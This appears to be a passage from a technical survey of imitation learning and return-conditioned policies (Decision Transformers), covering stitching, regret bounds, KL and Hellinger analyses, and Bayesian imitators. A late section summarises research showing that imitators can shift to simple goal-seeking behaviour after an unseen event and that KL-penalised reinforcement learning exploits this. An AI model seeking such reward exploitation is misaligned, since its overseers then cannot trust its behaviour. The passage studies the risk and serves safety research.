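This is a softmax over two actions whose scores are linear in the return. Each state has its own intercept $b_s$ and slope $k_s$. Now set $b_1=-k_1$. In the recorded context $(s_1,1)$, the score is $-k_1+k_1=0$, so both actions have probability 1/2, as the data require. The training loss is therefore the same for every value of $k_1$. In the requested context, however, the score is $-k_1+2k_1=k_1$, so

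$$\pi(a_2\mid s_1,2)=\sigma(k_1)$$

This can be any number between 0 and 1. At $s_2$, an intercept of −5 and a slope of 10 fit the data almost perfectly, giving $a_2$ a probability of 0.993 at a return of 1 and 0.007 at a return of 0. With those values fixed, changing $k_1$ has the following effect.

| $k_1$ | Training loss | Probability of $a_2$ at $(s_1,1)$ | Probability of $a_2$ at $(s_1,2)$ | Expected return for a request of 2 |
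|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.400 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.400 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.400 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.400 | 0.5 | 0.99995 | 1.99 |

With a slope of zero, the model's action probabilities at $s_1$ don't depend on the requested return, which reproduces the mixture assumption there. With $k_1=10$, both states have the same slope. The model almost always takes $a_2$ at $s_1$ and earns 1, which lowers the requested return to 1. At $(s_2,1)$ it takes $a_2$ again with probability 0.993, combining the first action of the early-reward trajectory with the second action of the late-reward one.

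This model's loss is 0.013 above the minimum, all of it from $s_2$. Doubling the shared slope to 20, with $b_1=-20$ and $b_2=-10$, reduces the excess to 0.0001 and raises the expected return to 1.99995. Policies can therefore come arbitrarily close to both the minimum loss and a return of 2. The constant gap in Theorem 3 comes from the mixture assumption, not from cross-entropy.

The loss allows every answer, so the architecture and the optimiser determine which one the model gives. Thrampoulidis's result on gradient descent applies to the model with one shared slope $k$. If all the weights start at zero, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $k$ eventually grow in the proportion −2 : −1 : 2. The score at $(s_1,2)$ is $b_1+2k$, which grows without limit, so the probability of $a_2$ approaches one.

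The result reverses if each possible return has its own weight $c_g$, as if 0, 1 and 2 were unrelated labels, so that the score is $b_s+c_g$. The training data contains no return of 2, so $c_2$ stays at zero and the score at $(s_1,2)$ is $b_1$. Training keeps $b_1$ close to $-c_1$ to match the even split at $(s_1,1)$, and it increases $c_1$ because a return of 1 goes with $a_2$ at $s_2$. This pushes $b_1$ down, so the probability of $a_2$ at $(s_1,2)$ approaches zero. Both models fit the same data with the same optimiser and approach the same minimum loss, yet they make opposite predictions when the requested return is 2.

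Like the shared-slope model, a Decision Transformer receives the return as a number. But its many layers process that number together with the state, so we can't predict its output from either calculation.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and separate states

Zhou and colleagues defend the mixture part of their assumption by suggesting that one can view a new trajectory as an interpolation of several recorded ones, which makes it intuitive to view the resulting policy as an interpolation too. They defend the same-last-state requirement by arguing that policies with a one-step context, which see only the current state and return-to-go, already satisfy it. They add that the requirement does not reduce generality in most generic problems, because the states there are independent.

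Interpolation estimates a value between known points, but the only return on record at $s_1$ is 1, so the operator's request for 2 requires extrapolation. The argument would fit better if the data at $s_1$ contained returns of 1 and 3. Even then its conclusion would not be certain, because a model with linear scores can produce a policy at 2 that is not a mixture of its policies at 1 and 3.

Extrapolation is hard to avoid when the aim is to beat the data. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why, using two conditions that the usual procedure meets if it stays within the data. The first request must be a return that the data source can produce from the starting state, and each later request must equal the previous one minus the reward received. In a deterministic problem, a policy that meets both conditions earns at most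 the return of the best recorded trajectory. Their example has one state, three steps and three trajectories with returns of 80, 81 and 75. The best available request, 81, reproduces a recorded trajectory, although a different combination of the recorded actions would earn more. An operator who wants more than 81 has to request a return outside the data or stop subtracting rewards in the usual way.

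The argument for the same-last-state requirement fails because the policy's inputs don't determine which data shaped its weights. The shared-slope model takes only the current state and return as input, yet its output at $(s_1,2)$ depends on the training data at $s_2$, where a higher return goes with $a_2$. A neural network also allows this influence because it uses the same weights in every state, whereas a lookup table with a separate row for each state would rule it out.

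The requirement also places few constraints on predictions in large state spaces. Zhou and colleagues limit it to discrete states, but even those may rarely recur. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, note that trajectories rarely cross outside small tabular problems. In their test environment, an agent moves boxes around a grid, and eight boxes on a five-by-five board have more than a million arrangements. If the agent reaches an arrangement absent from the data, no recorded trajectory ends in the same state, so the mixture assumption gives no prediction.

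Bortkiewicz and colleagues also found that networks trained on complete observed returns, without dynamic programming, could combine experience from separate tasks, and that larger networks did this better. Their agents learned value estimates from their own attempts and pursued goal states, so the result does not carry over directly to Decision Transformers. But it suggests that networks can generalise across states in ways that the same-last-state requirement excludes.

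### How much history the model sees

Context length is also an assumption, and it matters even without return conditioning. Suppose we use behaviour cloning to train two imitators on the late-reward and early-reward trajectories. At the minimum loss, a memoryless imitator, which sees only the current state, takes the best path with probability 1/4, because it picks the right action with probability 1/2 at each of two steps. A full-history imitator takes that path with probability 0, because $a_1$ always came after $a_2$ in the data.

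Both imitators earn 1 on average. The full-history imitator earns exactly 1 every time, while the memoryless one earns 0 in a quarter of runs, 1 in half and 2 in a quarter. On this dataset, cross-entropy favours the full-history imitator, even though only the memoryless one can outperform the demonstrators. The full-history imitator's total loss can fall to $2\log2$ (1.386), compared with $4\log2$ (2.773) for the memoryless one.

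Using a one-step context means assuming that earlier events are irrelevant to the choice at $s_2$. This holds for the environment, where the reward at $s_2$ depends only on the action there, but not for the recorded behaviour, in which the action at $s_2$ depended on the action at $s_1$.

In a return-conditioned policy, context length also determines which situations count as unseen. Suppose the operator requests a return of 2 and the model takes $a_2$ at $s_1$, which lowers the target to 1. A one-step policy's context is then $(s_2,1)$, which appears in the data with $a_2$ as its only action, so minimizing the loss determines what the policy does. A full-history model's context is $(s_1,2,a_2;\,s_2,1)$, which is unseen because it still contains the original request. Under the mixture assumption, the one-step policy earns between 1 and 1.5, while the full-history model may earn as little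 as 0.5. Brandfonbrener and colleagues likewise found that, in a simple navigation task, a memoryless return-conditioned policy could join two recorded segments, while a Decision Transformer reproduced a recorded trajectory.

### A failure that needs no mixture assumption

Theorem 2 in the same paper by Zhou and colleagues covers every return-conditioned learner with a one-step context, whatever its loss or architecture. Such a learner receives triples of state, return-to-go and action, and produces a policy. The proof uses two problems with different rewards that produce identical triples, and it requires no assumption about how the policy generalises.

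In the smallest version, each problem has one state $s$, two steps and two actions, L and R. In the constant problem, L has reward 1 and R has reward 0 at both steps. In the switching problem, R has reward 1 at step 1 and L has reward 1 at step 2, and the other action at each step has reward 0.

| Problem | Recorded actions | Rewards | Triple at step 1 | Triple at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | L, R | 1, 0 | $(s,1,\text{L})$ | $(s,0,\text{R})$ |
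| Constant | R, L | 0, 1 | $(s,1,\text{R})$ | $(s,1,\text{L})$ |
| Switching | L, L | 0, 1 | $(s,1,\text{L})$ | $(s,1,\text{L})$ |
| Switching | R, R | 1, 0 | $(s,1,\text{R})$ | $(s,0,\text{R})$ |

At each step, the two problems supply the same pair of triples. The learner therefore produces the same policy for both. The best return is also 2 in both, so the operator makes the same request. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy takes L at step 1. Its expected reward at that step is $p$ in the constant problem and $1-p$ in the switching problem:

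$$p+(1-p)=1$$

In at least one of the problems, the expected reward at step 1 is therefore at most 1/2. Step 2 can add at most 1, so the total is at most 1.5, which is at least 1/2 less than the best policy earns. Zhou and colleagues give the construction for any even number of steps, repeating the reward pattern every two steps.

They state that the loss of 1/2 occurs almost surely, which is correct for a learner that always produces the same policy from the same data. If training is random, one run may suit the constant problem and another may suit the switching problem. The argument then gives a loss of at least 1/2 on average over training runs, but not necessarily in every run.

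The rewards in the switching problem have to depend on the step. At step 2, the last step, the return-to-go is just the reward, so a learner that knew the step number could work out each action's reward from the triples. If rewards were the same at both steps, it could apply them to step 1 and identify the problem. In the construction, the two problems agree at step 2 and differ only at step 1, where the return-to-go combines the immediate reward with the later one. Adding the step number to the state does not help the learner tell them apart, because the triples match at each step separately.

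If the learner does not receive the step number, the failure can occur even when the reward for each action never changes. Suppose one problem always rewards L and its only recorded trajectory is R then L, while another always rewards R and its only recorded trajectory is L then R. Both yield the triples $(s,1,\text{L})$ and $(s,1,\text{R})$, but in opposite orders, which the learner cannot distinguish.

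A longer context removes the ambiguity, because subtracting one return-to-go from the previous one gives the reward. Adding the reward to each triple would also remove it. Theorem 2 therefore applies only to one-step contexts, while Theorem 3 covers every context length but requires the mixture assumption.

The argument behind Theorem 2 also explains why the shared-slope model succeeds in the three-state problem. Suppose we swap the rewards at $s_1$, so that $a_1$ gives 1 and $a_2$ gives 0, and leave $s_2$ unchanged. Two trajectories, one with $a_1$ twice and one with $a_2$ twice, now return 1 each and produce the same triples as the original dataset, so training yields the same shared-slope model. When an operator requests a return of 2, the model takes $a_2$ at $s_1$ for no reward, then $a_2$ at $s_2$, for a total return of about 1.00. Its return was 1.99 in the original problem because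 $a_2$ happens to be the better action in both states there.

No one-step policy can do well on both versions. Its expected rewards at $s_1$ add up to 1 across the two, and it can earn at most 1 at $s_2$ in each, so its two returns add up to at most 3. An even split at $s_1$ followed by $a_2$ at $s_2$ earns 1.5 in both, the most any one-step policy can guarantee. The mixture assumption permits exactly this policy, so it reasonably describes how a learner should act if it cannot tell the two versions apart, but nothing in the loss makes a network act that way.

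### Changing the data instead

Liu and colleagues avoid the unseen request. At each state, their policy requests the highest return that the data contain from that state, instead of subtracting rewards from an initial target. In the three-state problem, it requests 1 at both $s_1$ and $s_2$. Both contexts are in the data, so the loss determines the behaviour of a one-step policy without any assumption about unseen contexts. That policy splits evenly at $s_1$, then takes $a_2$, and earns 1.5.

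To reach 2, they relabel the recorded returns. Working backwards through each trajectory, the procedure replaces the return-to-go with

$$\tilde g_h=\max\{\,r_h+f^\star(s_{h+1}),\; r_h+\tilde g_{h+1}\,\}$$

where $f^\star(s_{h+1})$ is the highest return recorded from the next state before the current pass began. The highest return from $s_2$ is 1. At $s_1$, the late-reward trajectory keeps its return of 0 + 1 = 1, but the early-reward trajectory's return rises from 1 to 1 + 1 = 2. The context $(s_1,2)$ is now in the data, with $a_2$ as its only action. The policy requests 2 at $s_1$ and 1 at $s_2$, and takes the best path.

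Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic problem with $H$ steps, $H-1$ passes of relabelling are enough to find the best policy among those that use only actions the data source takes in each state. Here $H=2$, so one pass is enough. Theorem 2 does not apply to relabelling because the method uses the rewards themselves. If the rewards at $s_1$ are reversed, relabelling assigns the return of 2 to $a_1$ instead.

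The policy still needs a short context, because the relabelled data contain no full history in which $a_2$ at $s_1$ leads to a return of 1 at $s_2$. Relabelling thus does the stitching before training. Ghugare and colleagues propose a similar approach, data augmentation that adds missing combinations of states and goals to the training set.

### What the candidate assumptions predict

Liu and colleagues also use a weaker assumption about generalisation, which limits how quickly the policy can change with the requested return:

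$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,h,g_1),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,h,g_2)\big)\le\gamma\,|g_1-g_2|$$

TV is the total variation distance, which for two actions is the difference in the probability of $a_2$. They use the condition to show that small errors in an estimated return do little harm. At $(s_1,2)$, the condition allows any probability for $a_2$ between $1/2-\gamma$ and $1/2+\gamma$. But a policy that fits the data at $s_2$ must switch from $a_1$ to $a_2$ as the return rises from 0 to 1, so $\gamma$ has to be about 1 or more, and the condition then allows any probability for $a_2$ at $(s_1,2)$.

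A nearest-trajectory rule copies the recorded context closest to the new one. The closest context to $(s_1,2)$ is $(s_1,1)$, so this rule also predicts an even split. If the model instead copies one whole recorded trajectory, the prediction depends on how it breaks ties, because the two recorded trajectories are equally close. In Zhou and colleagues' maze and robot tests, the Decision Transformer failed to combine recorded segments, which is compatible with both copying and mixing.

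A short context has no effect at $s_1$, where there is no history to leave out. It matters only at $s_2$, because it makes the context after a successful first step match one in the recorded data.

The table compares these assumptions for a policy with a one-step context. It also includes the model with a separate weight for each return.

| Assumption | Probability of $a_2$ at $(s_1,2)$ | Expected return for a request of 2 |
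|---|---|---|
| Mixture of recorded policies in the same state | 1/2 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Nearest recorded context | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Smoothness in the return, with $\gamma$ large enough to fit the data | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 2 |
| One slope shared by both states, $k=10$ | 0.99995 | 1.99 |
| Separate weight for each return, gradient descent from zero | Approaches 0 | Approaches 1 |
| Short context and nothing else | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 2 |

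## Statistical guarantees for new sequences from the same source

A model asked for a return that is not in its data is outside that data from the first step. If runs instead start in situations drawn from the process that produced the data, theorists can prove how well a policy trained with cross-entropy will perform, without assuming that it mixes recorded trajectories. In the standard test, the policy acts in new runs with a horizon of $H$ steps. The policy's regret is the demonstrator's expected total reward minus its own.

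### When each state is a separate problem

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analyse a learner that treats every state at every time step as a separate problem, so it does not generalise between states. There are $|S|$ states, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. Behaviour cloning on $N$ trajectories then copies the right action for every state and step that appear together in the data, so it can go wrong only in a state that the data never show at that step.

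New runs by the demonstrator rarely reach such states either. If the demonstrator is in some state at step $t$ with probability $p$, all $N$ trajectories miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The state's expected contribution to the missed probability is

$$p(1-p)^N \;\le\; p\,e^{-pN} \;\le\; \frac{1}{eN}$$

At each step, the expected total probability of the missed states is therefore at most $|S|/(eN)$. With 100 states and 1,000 trajectories, this is 3.7%. Common states are almost never missed, and missing a very rare state adds little to the total.

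Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that any policy that copies the recorded actions has expected regret of at most a constant times $|S|H^2/N$, whatever it does in the missed states. For demonstrators who act at random, they analyse a cross-entropy-minimising policy that matches the recorded action frequencies in states with data and picks actions uniformly elsewhere. They obtain the same bound up to a factor of $\log N$. The guarantee needs no assumption about generalisation because the demonstrator seldom visits the states where generalisation would matter.

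The factor $H^2$ reflects an old worry about behaviour cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues recall an argument that Ross and Bagnell made in 2010. Suppose the policy makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and earns nothing from its first error onwards. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;\min\{H,\;\varepsilon H^2\}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the policy loses 4.9 of a possible 100 over 100 steps, but 368 of a possible 1,000 over 1,000 steps.

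Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which a policy with this error rate has a loss of order $\varepsilon H^2$, but behaviour cloning solves that example perfectly from one trajectory. Rajaraman and colleagues prove the stronger claim that every learner has regret of order $|S|H^2/N$ on some problem. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) describes the construction. In each good state, one action earns a reward of 1 and leads to another randomly chosen good state, while every other action leads to a bad state with no reward and no exit. In a state missing from the data, the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where each action leads, so it has a constant chance of getting stuck.

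Asking the demonstrator for advice in each state the learner reaches during training does not improve this worst case. If the demonstrator is deterministic, knowing how the environment responds to each action lets the learner plan a recovery after a mistake, which reduces $H^2$ to $H^{3/2}$. But the learner then needs a rule besides cross-entropy to choose among the policies that copy the data.

### Counting each lost trajectory once

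Foster and colleagues replace the table of states with a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate policies. They assume realizability, which here means that the demonstrator's own policy is one of the candidates. They also compare policies by the whole trajectories they produce, using the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2=2-2\sum_\tau\sqrt{P(\tau)\,Q(\tau)}$$

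It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no trajectory in common.

Minimising cross-entropy selects the candidate that gives the recorded actions the highest total probability. A standard calculation shows that this candidate is probably close to the demonstrator. Let $P^*$ be the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and $P^\pi$ a candidate's. For one trajectory from the demonstrator,

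$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P^*}\sqrt{\frac{P^\pi(\tau)}{P^*(\tau)}}=\sum_\tau\sqrt{P^*(\tau)P^\pi(\tau)}=1-\tfrac12 D_H^2(P^\pi,P^*)$$

For $N$ independent trajectories, the product of these square roots has an expected value of $(1-D_H^2/2)^N$, which is at most $e^{-ND_H^2/2}$. By Markov's inequality, the candidate fits the data at least as well as the demonstrator's own policy with at most this probability. Adding up the probabilities for all candidates beyond a given distance shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the selected policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

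$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^*)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The horizon does not appear in the bound because each trajectory counts as a single observation. The calculation compares every candidate with the demonstrator's policy, so it requires realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's policy must be one of the candidates.

A small distance implies a small regret. In the simplest case, the demonstrator, environment and starting state are fixed, so the source produces only one trajectory. If the learned policy departs from it with probability $\rho$, then $D_H^2=2-2\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is at least $\rho$. Each departure loses at most $R$, the largest possible total reward, so the regret is at most $R\,D_H^2$. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of $4R\,D_H^2$ for any deterministic demonstrator, even if the environment is random. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories and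 99% confidence, the regret is at most about 15% of $R$, and this percentage does not depend on trajectory length.

This does not contradict the $H^2$ result. In Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, $R$ equals $H$ because there is a reward at every step, and $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$ because a policy may follow a different rule at each step. A transformer uses the same weights at every step, so $\log|\Pi|$ does not grow with $H$ unless longer tasks need a larger class. If the total reward also has a fixed range, the bound does not depend on $H$.

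Foster and colleagues tested this with imitators that had the same architecture as the demonstrator, which guarantees realizability. As they lengthened the runs, regret did not grow noticeably in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game Beamrider. Regret did grow in a task that requires closing nested brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also required a more complex demonstrator.

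If the demonstrator's choices are random, the worst-case regret shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$ instead of $1/N$. With a reward at every step, learning a useful policy can require on the order of $H^2$ trajectories, even with only two candidate policies. Datasets for return conditioning often mix several behaviours, so the random case is probably more relevant to Decision Transformers.

Random errors in the demonstrations are an even greater problem when the aim is to recover the underlying policy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives a guarantee that contains the factor $(1-\eta)^{-H-2}$, where $\eta$ is the known noise rate and $H$ is the horizon. It also proves that learning from recorded data cannot avoid exponential growth of this kind. At a noise rate of 5% and a horizon of 100, the factor is about 190.

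Continuous actions cause a different problem. A policy whose steering angle is always off by a millionth of a degree may drive well, but it shares no trajectory with a deterministic demonstrator, so the squared Hellinger distance between them is 2. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore considers such distances unsuitable for continuous control, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) adds that neither log loss nor counting mistakes can work for a deterministic demonstrator with continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for a class of simple smooth policies, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even if the error on the demonstrator's own trajectories is small. Longer demonstrations do not help. These are worst-case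 results, and the walking task in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions.

### When no candidate matches the source

Realizability is hard to defend for a model of text written by millions of people. Without it, some error remains no matter how much data there is, because even the best candidate differs from the source. Rohatgi and colleagues study how much worse the selected policy can be than the best candidate. Their approximation factor is the ratio of the two policies' squared Hellinger distances from the source, leaving out the error due to limited data.

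This factor can become large. For example, suppose it snows on one day in 100, each drive has 100 steps, and the demonstrator always takes the same action at a given step in given weather. The two candidates are policies A and B. Policy A copies the dry drives exactly, but in snow it gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.01 at every step. Policy B copies the snow drives exactly, but on dry days it gives the demonstrator's first action a probability of 0.1.

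| Candidate | Drives that match the demonstrator's | KL divergence from demonstrator to candidate | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 4.61 | 0.02 |
| B | 11% | 2.28 | 1.35 |

With unlimited data, training selects B, which has the smaller KL divergence, even though B is 68 times worse than A in Hellinger distance. If drives had fewer than 50 steps, training would select A. Each further step in snow adds to A's KL divergence, even though the drive has already gone wrong. That drive counts only once in the Hellinger distance, so A's distance stays at about 0.02 however long the drives are.

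Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the approximation factor for log loss grows in proportion to $H$ in the worst case. Their matching upper bound assumes that every candidate gives each action at least $1/W$ times its true probability.

Changing the loss at each step cannot remove this growth. In a worst-case construction, every method that fits a policy one step at a time has an approximation factor of at least order $H$, even with unlimited data. The construction is extreme, because the best candidate's squared distance from the source is only $2^{-H}$. The $\rho$-estimator, a method from statistics, keeps the factor constant for any horizon. It compares candidates by the probabilities they give to whole trajectories, and limits how much any single trajectory can count. But it has to test each candidate against the one that does best against it, which makes it impractical for large networks.

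Polynomial-time algorithms probably cannot keep the factor constant, or even let it grow much more slowly than every power of $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues show this for simple softmax models with fixed features, under the standard cryptographic assumption that finding a hidden parity rule in noisy data is hard. A factor of $\sqrt H$ remains possible. When there are only two possible tokens, their algorithm learns $K$ steps at a time and reduces the factor to about $H/K$, but the data and computation it needs grow exponentially with $K$.

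Xu and colleagues measure both the selected policy and the best candidate by KL divergence over whole sequences. If $G$ is an upper limit on the log ratio between the true probability of an action and a candidate's, their bound for a class that uses one rule $\pi_0\in\Pi_0$ at every step is, up to a constant,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P^{\hat\pi})\lesssim(1+\varepsilon)\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P^\pi)+\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{(HG+1)\log(|\Pi_0|/\delta)}{N}$$

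for any $\varepsilon>0$. The approximation factor is now $1+\varepsilon$, with no dependence on $H$. Training targets the same KL divergence that the bound measures, and the chain rule makes that divergence exactly the sum of the errors at each step. For Hellinger distance, the corresponding sum can exceed the distance between whole sequences by a factor of up to $H$.

The second term, the estimation error, does grow with $H$. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that selects one of the candidates can avoid this growth. Suppose it snows on one day in 1,000 and the data contain 1,000 drives, each from a different day. Two candidates differ only in snow, where one turns left with probability 0.9 at every step and the other turns right with probability 0.9. One of them is the demonstrator's policy. With probability 0.37 the data contain no snow, and no method can then do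 better than guess between the two. The wrong choice adds 1.76 to the KL divergence for every step driven in snow, so the expected divergence is at least 0.03 for drives of 100 steps and 0.32 for drives of 1,000. The resulting squared Hellinger distance averages less than 0.0004, however long the drives are.

Xu and colleagues describe the growing approximation factor as an artefact of Hellinger distance. But in the example with policies A and B, training selects B whichever distance we use, and B matches the demonstrator on only 11% of drives. B is the better candidate by KL divergence, so its approximation factor is 1, but we can infer little from this about how well B drives. For total rewards between 0 and 1, Xu and colleagues bound the regret by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This bound is 1.07 for B, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. A factor that does not grow with the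 horizon is useful only if the best candidate's divergence is small, and as they acknowledge, that divergence typically grows with $H$. KL is also an average, so we cannot tell from it which sequences the model gives too little probability. The coverage profile measures this.

### How often the model leaves the support

A bound on either distance also limits how often a rollout produces something the source never would. Let $P$ be the source's distribution over sequences, $Q$ the model's, and $m$ the total probability that $Q$ gives to sequences outside the support of $P$. The model then has $1-m$ left for sequences inside the support. By Jensen's inequality,

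$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=-\sum_{\tau:P(\tau)>0}P(\tau)\log\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)}\;\ge\;-\log\sum_{\tau:P(\tau)>0}Q(\tau)=-\log(1-m)\;\ge\;m$$

The model's probability $m$ outside the support is therefore at most $1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, which is at most the KL divergence. Squared Hellinger distance gives a similar bound directly, because sequences outside the support contribute exactly $m$ to its sum. In the example with a million candidates and 1,000 trajectories, at most 3.7% of rollouts leave the demonstrator's support.

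Neither distance depends on how the model divides $m$ among the impossible sequences. Two driving policies can be equally far from the demonstrator even if one pulls over whenever it gets lost and the other accelerates. The regret bounds cover both policies only because they assume that the loss on any run is at most $R$. Without such a limit, the expected harm from a rare departure can be arbitrarily large.

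Information from outside the support can also matter for ordinary runs. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with a state that the demonstrator never visits, although its action there would show which of two policies it follows. Recorded trajectories therefore lack this information. A learner that deliberately goes to that state and asks the demonstrator what it would do can identify the right policy within a few episodes.

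The same limitation applies to requested returns. Cross-entropy averages a return-conditioned policy's errors over the returns in the data. If $p(g)$ is the share of trajectories with initial return $g$, and $\mathrm{KL}_g$ is the policy's average divergence on those trajectories, then

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_g p(g)\,\mathrm{KL}_g\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\mathrm{KL}_g\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{p(g)}$$

For a return that occurs in 1% of trajectories, the divergence can be 100 times the average, which is why theorists assume return coverage, a lower limit on $p(g)$. For a return that never occurs, $p(g)$ is zero and there is no bound. In the three-state problem, the probability of $a_2$ after a request for 2 could therefore be anywhere between 0 and 1. The limit on $m$ does not help, because it applies only to runs that start inside the support, and this request starts every run outside it.

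### Priors over demonstrators

A Bayesian imitator makes definite predictions outside the support, and these depend on an explicit assumption. It starts with a prior weight for each candidate policy, multiplies that weight by the probability the candidate gave to the recorded actions, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then predicts with the weighted mixture. This resembles Zhou and colleagues' mixture assumption, except that the components are possible demonstrators instead of policies for recorded trajectories. The mixture can therefore give probability to an action that nobody took in the current state.

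If two candidates give the recorded actions the same probabilities, no amount of such data changes the ratio of their weights. Suppose that in the three-state problem the prior gives weight 0.9 to the policy with $k_1=10$ and 0.1 to the one with $k_1=-10$, and that the two policies agree everywhere else. The imitator then takes $a_2$ with probability 0.9 when the operator requests 2. Swapping the prior weights changes this probability to 0.1.

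In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an imitator whose prior covers all computable predictors and favours simple ones, halving a predictor's weight for each extra bit in its program. They show that this imitator cannot rule out simple behaviour after an event that has never happened before, even if the demonstrator would never behave that way.

The proof pairs each candidate with a modified copy that acts identically until the event occurs and then pursues some simple goal. If describing the event, the goal and the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the copy has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's prior weight. Both predict the data before the event equally well, so this ratio stays the same. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the new behaviour a total weight of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$, or roughly one in a million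 for 20 bits. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A weight of one in a million matters if a second process searches for high reward. Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for departing from the original model. Switching entirely to a behaviour with that weight adds a penalty of at most about 20 bits over the whole run, however long it is, and the extra reward may outweigh that. This can happen even if the imitator is close to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator never takes some action and the imitator takes it with probability 0.001, the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator is only about 0.001 nats. A fine-tuned policy that also takes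 the action with probability 0.001 can have zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

The theorem concerns exact Bayesian prediction, which is computationally intractable, and a trained network may generalise differently. As a partial test, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty based on the Mixtral-8x7B base model. The base model tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviour, and the reinforcement learning exploited this.

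An imitator can also ask the demonstrator to act when its candidates disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) allows any finite or countable list of candidates, provided the true demonstrator has positive prior weight. At each step, the imitator keeps the candidates with enough posterior weight relative to the others. It takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any kept candidate gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to act. If the imitator keeps two candidates, one giving left and right probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.2 and 0.8, it goes left with probability 0.2, goes right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7.

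As long as the true demonstrator is among the candidates it keeps, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. It therefore never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never take, even in a new context. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator less and less often over time, and that events sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. The second result assumes that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. The environment need not restart between attempts.

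In a simulation with about half a million candidates, the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. The theoretical limit on asking, which bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, is far looser. With equal prior weights and this simulation's settings, the bound exceeds $10^{50}$, while the sum cannot exceed 32,768.

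Cohen, Hutter and Nanda name the realizability assumption as a main weakness, since a computer model of a person will never match that person exactly. The user must also set the threshold for discarding candidates well below the true demonstrator's prior weight, which is usually unknown. Finally, the method needs a demonstrator who can take over in any context where the candidates disagree. A return-conditioned policy has no such demonstrator when the operator requests a return that no demonstrator knows how to achieve.

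## From non-zero probability to useful probability

Training with cross-entropy keeps some probability on every recorded trajectory, but it can be too little to be useful. The guaranteed minimum for a single trajectory can be as low as $10^{-47}$, and if its actual probability were that low, no feasible number of rollouts would produce it.

If a behaviour has probability $p$ in each of $k$ independent runs, the chance that it occurs at least once is

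$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Probability per run | 1 run | 256 runs | 10,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 92% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 23% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 1% | 63% |

If a behaviour has probability $p$ on each run, it takes about $3/p$ runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a model writes a correct program with probability 0.001, someone who samples 3,000 programs will probably get a correct one, but they also need a test to tell it from the failures. An unwanted behaviour matters even without such a test, because every run has consequences. If a driving policy runs a red light once in a million drives, a fleet that makes a million drives a day will run at least one red light on 63% of days.

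### Responses that a model makes too rare

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile, which measures how much of the source's output a model makes too rare. For a source $P$, a model $Q$ and a number $N\ge 1$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(P\|Q)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

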